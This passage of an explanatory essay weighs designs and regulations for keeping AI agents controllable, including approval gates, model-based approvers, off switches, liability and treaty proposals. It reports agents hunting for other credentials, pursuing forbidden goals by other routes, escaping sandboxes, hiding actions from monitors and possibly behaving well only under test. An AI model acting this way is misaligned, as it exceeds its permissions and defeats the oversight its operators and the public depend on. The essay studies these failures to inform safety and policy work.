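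This fits Hong and colleagues' review of benchmarks, in which only agents with a fixed job had checkable rules that applied across tasks. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for these agents had no such rules, so a narrow job makes rules easier to write but doesn't ensure that anyone writes them.

Sapien uses temporary rules for each request. Before the agent starts, a model that sees only the request and the tool descriptions writes a policy, which the software then enforces. In effect, this turns a general assistant into a specialised one for the length of a task. In the to-do list example, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. Once the list arrives, the model writes further rules for the tasks on it.

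Hong and colleagues object to rules written by a model because they make people depend on the model's judgement again, though they also consider it impractical to ask users to write precise rules for every request. The objection is sound, but it applies only to the step where a model writes Sapien's policy. Sapien enforces the policy reliably even when the policy is wrong, and people can inspect it before the agent acts. Vague requests are a harder problem. If the user says "handle my inbox", Sapien permits everything the request might cover, so the policy is loosest when the user has given the agent the most discretion.

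General tools cause a similar difficulty. Software can determine what a payment tool will do from the recipient and the amount, but it would have to analyse a Python program to determine what the program will do. Rules written in code therefore suit an invoice assistant better than a coding agent, which mostly writes and runs programs.

### Asking a person first

When a rule can't settle whether an action is acceptable, the software can hold the action until a person approves it. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends checking riskier actions more carefully. Reading a record needs little checking, while a payment or another irreversible step may need more evidence or a person's confirmation. Xu also describes separating a planner, which proposes the steps and the limits on them, from an executor with fewer permissions. A person could then approve one plan instead of approving each action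 separately.

The invoice company has to decide how often its assistant should ask for approval. If the assistant asks about all 300 payments a month and each request takes two minutes to check, the clerk spends ten hours a month checking them. If it asks only about new suppliers, changed bank details and amounts above $5,000, there might be 15 requests, which take half an hour. The other 285 payments then go through without the clerk's review, subject to the rules in code. Either way, an urgent payment at midnight may have to wait until morning for approval.

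People may also stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests and, over time, pay less attention to what they approve. Most requests may deserve approval, so this rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the 70 that users refused could include all ten or none. To find out whether the check works, someone would have to measure how often users refuse harmful requests.

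Some users turn the requests off, so nobody approves individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to a 2026 study by Anthropic. The share is more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an anonymous summary of the study.

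Experienced users may be supervising differently. The summary also says that users interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they interrupt more often when something seems unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise a coding agent if the user can restore an earlier version of the program. It is less suitable for payments, because the bank may have sent the money before the clerk notices anything strange.

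Shavit and colleagues worried in 2023 that approval could become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether a minimum review time would help. They also pointed out that the person approving an action needs enough context to understand it. For example, a clerk who sees only "Pay Acme $4,800?" has almost nothing to check. If the screen also shows the invoice, the order and that the supplier's bank details changed last week, the clerk has a reason to telephone the supplier.

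### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most of the human approvals with a second model. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check. A fast filter screens the rest, and the model reasons more carefully about any that look dangerous. The model mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, whereas Bengio's guardrail estimates how much harm the action would add. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

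The second stage reduces interruptions but increases missed dangers. On Anthropic's internal data, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of *overeager* ones, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. With both stages, the system blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of overeager ones. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would face about one mistaken block instead of 17. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

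In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An invoice assistant could make the same mistake if its manager says "clear the backlog" and it pays invoices the company is disputing.

Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip approvals, but warns that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks a person. That person sees a few difficult cases instead of hundreds of routine ones, and so may read them more carefully.

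### When the agent has open access

With open access, the invoice assistant could deal with a supplier that accepts bills only through an unfamiliar website. It could register, download the form, write a program to convert it and submit the result, even though nobody had built a tool for any of these steps. The ability to handle such unplanned tasks is the main benefit of a general agent, and the stricter designs lose most of it.

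The company can predict that the assistant will try to get the invoices paid, but not how. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. A user told another agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. An invoice assistant that behaved in the same way might use the finance director's login when its own expired, or pay the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names.

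Prohibiting an action may not work if the agent can bring about the same result another way. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is forbidden to take an action but persuades someone by email to take it. They recommend limiting the agent's contact with the outside world to channels that people monitor. A sandbox can do this, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way out of theirs. Anthropic says that sandboxes also take a lot of upkeep, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

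A company can get some of the benefit by letting the assistant try anything on a copy of its accounts. A person then reviews the proposed changes before they reach the real accounts. This works for bookkeeping but not for the supplier's website, because the company has no copy of it.

### Stopping an agent halfway

All five designs rely on people being able to step in when something goes wrong. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines controllability as a running system's ability to remain "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" while staying useful when nobody intervenes. Controllability in the wider sense also includes predicting what a system will do.

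They list five requirements, illustrated here by an order to stop paying Acme. The order must outrank the clerk's earlier request to pay (*authority*) and take effect before the next payment (*interruptibility*). The software must block the payment rather than only tell the model not to make it (*runtime enforceability*). The order must still apply 40 steps later (*persistence*), and a record must show who gave it and what happened (*auditability*).

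A test of current agents used 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction the agent should obey. An agent running on GPT-5.2 continued towards the forbidden result in 63 per cent of them. Two sets of add-on safety skills reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the rate stayed at 90 per cent or higher. Agents often acknowledged the restriction, then looked for another route to the same goal.

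The experiment mostly measures whether an agent obeys a written restriction, because Li and colleagues put the restriction in the task description. It doesn't test the separate control layer that they propose, so the figures don't mean that an off switch would fail 58 per cent of the time. The researchers also developed many of the tasks with techniques for getting models to misbehave, and they counted some answers as failures because they contained harmful advice, even if the agent took no action. The results are still good evidence against relying on the model's obedience alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger control could also block harmless work and interrupt people unnecessarily.

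Even an off switch that always works can leave a task half done. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is turned off after sending two invitations to a meeting for five people. They suggest preparing a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. The invoice assistant needs a similar fallback, because if it stops after marking an invoice as paid but before sending the money, the accounts will be wrong and the supplier unpaid. The order to stop must also reach any other agents the assistant has started.

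Shavit and colleagues suggest that people should be able to withdraw one kind of permission, such as access to financial credentials, without stopping the whole agent. The invoice assistant could then keep reading invoices while a person investigates the payments. They also suggest that agents pause after a set time until someone renews their permission, so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep running. Both measures work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, provided that it has no other credentials or way around the block. Redirecting an agent is harder because the model has to interpret the new instruction correctly and keep following it.

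## Whether law and competition allow the more controllable design

A company that restricts its own invoice assistant bears most of the drawbacks and gets most of the protection. A developer that limits the agents it sells may lose customers to rivals, while the lower risk of an accident benefits everyone, including those rivals. If Gwern is right that customers will pay for autonomy, few developers will choose the more controllable design unless something changes their incentives.

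*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the companies racing towards superintelligence as stuck in a collective action problem. The paper, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

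### Two developers and one market

In an example with invented numbers, two developers share a market worth 100, and each earns 50 if they sell similar agents. If only one limits its agent, it loses 10 in revenue to the other. Each agent with open access causes an expected harm of 24. The public bears 12 of this, and each developer bears 6 because an accident damages trust in the whole industry. The table shows one developer's revenue minus its share of the harm.

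| | Rival limits its agent | Rival sells an open agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer limits its agent | 50 | 34 |
| Developer sells an open agent | 54 | 38 |

A developer that sells the open agent gains 10 in revenue and bears only 6 of the harm, so it is better off by 4 whatever its rival does. If both sell open agents, each ends up with 38 instead of 50, and the public bears a harm of 24. A developer would choose differently if its share of the harm exceeded the added revenue.

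| Change | Gain from selling an open agent | Cost to its developer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Open |
| The developer must pay for all the harm | 10 | 24 | Limited |
| Victims recover only a fifth of their losses | 10 | 9.6 | Open |
| Limited agents improve, so that limiting loses only 5 | 5 | 6 | Limited |
| Both agree to limit, auditors catch half of all breaches, and the fine is 10 | 10 | 11 | Limited |

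Liability works only if victims can recover enough of their losses. An agreement to pause or limit open agents would raise each developer's payoff by 12 compared with both selling them, but each could still gain 4 by secretly breaking it. Audits would change these payoffs only if a breach led to a fine, lost customers or some other penalty.

Reducing the alignment tax is the only change in the table that doesn't require a court ruling or an agreement. Hong and colleagues found that the rules in code they tested raised success rates, so the tax may already be low for agents with a fixed job. It is probably higher for a general assistant, because its customers are paying for the unplanned tasks that a strict design excludes.

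### Banning long-term planners

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* that governments should prohibit developers from building some long-term planning agents (LTPAs). *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published by CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a fellow, quotes their main proposal: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs".

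On a Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen's interviewer gave the paper's definition of a *long-term planning agent* (LTPA) as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The definition doesn't require the system to carry out its plans, so it covers a general planner that only prints them. This fits Yudkowsky's view of the danger better than Karnofsky's.

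Cohen wants a ban because he thinks nobody can test such a system safely. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape human control gives it an opportunity to escape. A simulated test stops working once an agent can recognise the simulation, because the agent then has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on weaker agents would be irrelevant to agents that can recognise a test.

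A regulator would therefore have to look at how a developer built the system. It would check whether the system was trained to be as competent as possible at long-term goals, and with enough computing power that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities. Cohen calls a threshold on computing power crude and doesn't commit to a number. He would exempt systems below the threshold and pure imitators of people, because a perfect imitation of a person would choose actions about as well as that person does, however much computing power the imitation takes.

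Language models are hard to classify as either imitators or long-term planners. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as hybrids, technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate text. Developers now use outcome-based training to prepare models for long tasks, and a regulator would have to decide how much of this training turns an imitator into a long-term planner. The definition also doesn't specify how long a "long" period is, so a developer might train a model on one-day tasks and sell an agent that runs for a month. Cohen also accepts that someone could retrain an imitator towards another goal and unlock abilities it had not shown.

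The ban would also stop some harmless planners. Cohen admits this, but he doesn't expect researchers to find a precise boundary between harmless and dangerous planners soon, and he thinks it's too risky for governments to wait for one.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) objects to relying on training computation, because agents can get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while working. A limit on that computation would also be hard to apply, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, and several agents can divide the work.

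Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If regulators know that every sequence of 19 actions carries very low risk, they can treat sequences of 20 as low-risk and allow them. Before allowing 21, they would need evidence that sequences of 20 also carry very low risk. Unlike a side-effect penalty, this limit doesn't require anyone to define or observe every dangerous state of the world, because a developer can record the actions directly.

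However, the count depends on what qualifies as an action, and running a program counts as one no matter how much the program does. An agent that reaches its limit might also leave its unfinished work for another agent, much as OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a shared service. A person who approves every continuation without reading anything would satisfy the rule but add no control.

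### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre turns his objection to combining autonomy, generality and intelligence into five tiers of regulation.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
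| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guarantee that the risk is low enough, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system has strong generality if its scope is wide, it performs tasks it was not specifically trained for, and it can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. It has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, consequential tasks without much supervision, or could easily be made to do so.

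Under the words "easily be made to" in that last definition, a chatbot already counts as autonomous if a customer could turn it into an agent with a short script. But this wording may cover too many systems. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, almost every leading chatbot belongs in tier 3, and hardly any system would be general and intelligent but passive, a combination he wants to encourage. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either kind of model would be less useful, so the competition problem would return.

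A regulator would also have to define "easily", perhaps by testing each model on long tasks in a standard scaffold. Some dangerous systems would fall into too low a tier because they are narrow. Aguirre's example is an expert system for virology, which he thinks probably belongs in a higher tier even if it is passive.

His proposal on liability addresses the competition problem more directly. The developer of a system that is strong in all three properties would be liable for the harm it does, even without proof of fault. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so all the companies responsible for a product would be liable and have to sort out the shares among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability, which usually requires proof of fault, by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably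 controllable. In the example, the open agent's developer would pay for much more of the harm, while the limited agent's developer would not.

This could begin before regulators agree on detailed standards. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and Aguirre himself says that preventing large-scale harm ultimately takes regulation.

The caps in tier 4 are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use. They are easier to check than autonomy or generality, but better algorithms would weaken them. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading general models improved as quickly, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about 10²⁵ in five years, well below the cap.

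### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will develop it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. According to Euronews (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had not signed, although Suleyman had said that nobody should invent superintelligence before proving it safe.

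The organisers present AI tools as the better alternative, but the statement doesn't require anyone to build them. A general, autonomous agent that performs as well as a good human professional would still be legal. The preamble describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A regulator could confirm that a system meets this description only by testing it after it is finished, which is too late for a ban on development.

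Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would regulate AI training in advance, based on the amount of computation used. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. These limits are strict enough to prohibit new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted computation.

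Such a threshold indirectly favours narrow systems, because they usually need less computation. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. But a general agent trained just under the threshold would be legal, and better algorithms would make such agents more capable each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. All of these plans, from Cohen's ban to the treaty, were still proposals in December 2026.

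### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding law, and some of its rules depend on generality. As Osogami explains, the Act's "general-purpose" models are essentially models with broad initial training that can do a wide range of tasks or be adapted to do them. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train one, regulators presume it has high-impact capabilities. The developer then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation.

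Developers can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by 6. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

The threshold doesn't depend on autonomy, because running a model in a loop for a week doesn't change the compute used to train it. Osogami thinks that a highly autonomous agent built into critical infrastructure could still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, because its failures could spread widely. The Act gives makers of narrow models a small advantage by sparing them these duties, but the paperwork is unlikely to outweigh the value of a product that can do thousands of jobs. Aguirre also complains that the Act doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk, exempts military systems and is hard to enforce against American companies.

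The United States has no comparable law. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government later withdrew it. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. However, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering whether existing liability law can hold them accountable for wrongdoing.

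The task force's work could affect the choice of design more than the EU's threshold does. If American courts held developers liable for most of what their agents do, selling an open agent would cost more even without a new statute. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of the president's 4 October announcement, or by about the start of February 2027.

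### Pauses and promises in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported for Time, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI paused again after another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

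During those 11 days, agents testing OpenAI's defences found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The September pause limited what the models could reach during training, but OpenAI then resumed training general models. Still, the pauses show that a developer will sometimes act alone when accidents do it enough harm. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But an 11-day pause is a small sacrifice compared with permanently selling a less autonomous product.

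Outside checks also proved useful that year. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord containing a general promise to carry out such checks. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

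The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Because the main American rivals all signed the accord, a company that keeps its promise is less likely to fall behind for doing so. But the only penalty for a breach is embarrassment, so in the two-developer example the accord resembles the audits without the fine. The accord also gives no advantage to narrower systems, because a company can meet every commitment while selling a fully general, autonomous agent if its controls work.

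Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets out another response, called "pacing". Governments would decide in advance at what point automated AI research becomes severely risky. If developers passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more quickly. IFP, an American policy institute, adds that such measures should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. Pacing might lead developers to sell more products built on existing models, but those products could include agents.

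### Keeping AI a tool for a limited time

A permanent limit on autonomy would need nearly every developer in the world to keep to it, while a temporary one might need only the few companies that can build the strongest systems. Those companies would keep AI a tool for a while, use it to solve the safety problems of agents, and then lift the limit. They would lose some revenue in the meantime but would not give up the market permanently.

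The reply is that a full pause would also be temporary, and that inspectors could enforce it more easily. They can see fairly clearly whether a company is training a large new model. They would find it harder to tell when a tool has become an agent, because each change, such as removing one confirmation, looks minor. A company that keeps improving its tools also stays close to having a dangerous agent, while one that has stopped training gets no closer. But a full pause would probably have to last longer, because researchers would have to work without improved tools.

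The number of parties needed depends on how much time the work takes. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates assume a complete halt. Developers that built only tools could keep improving them and might stay ahead for longer, unless a rival stole or downloaded a model and added the loop that makes it an agent.
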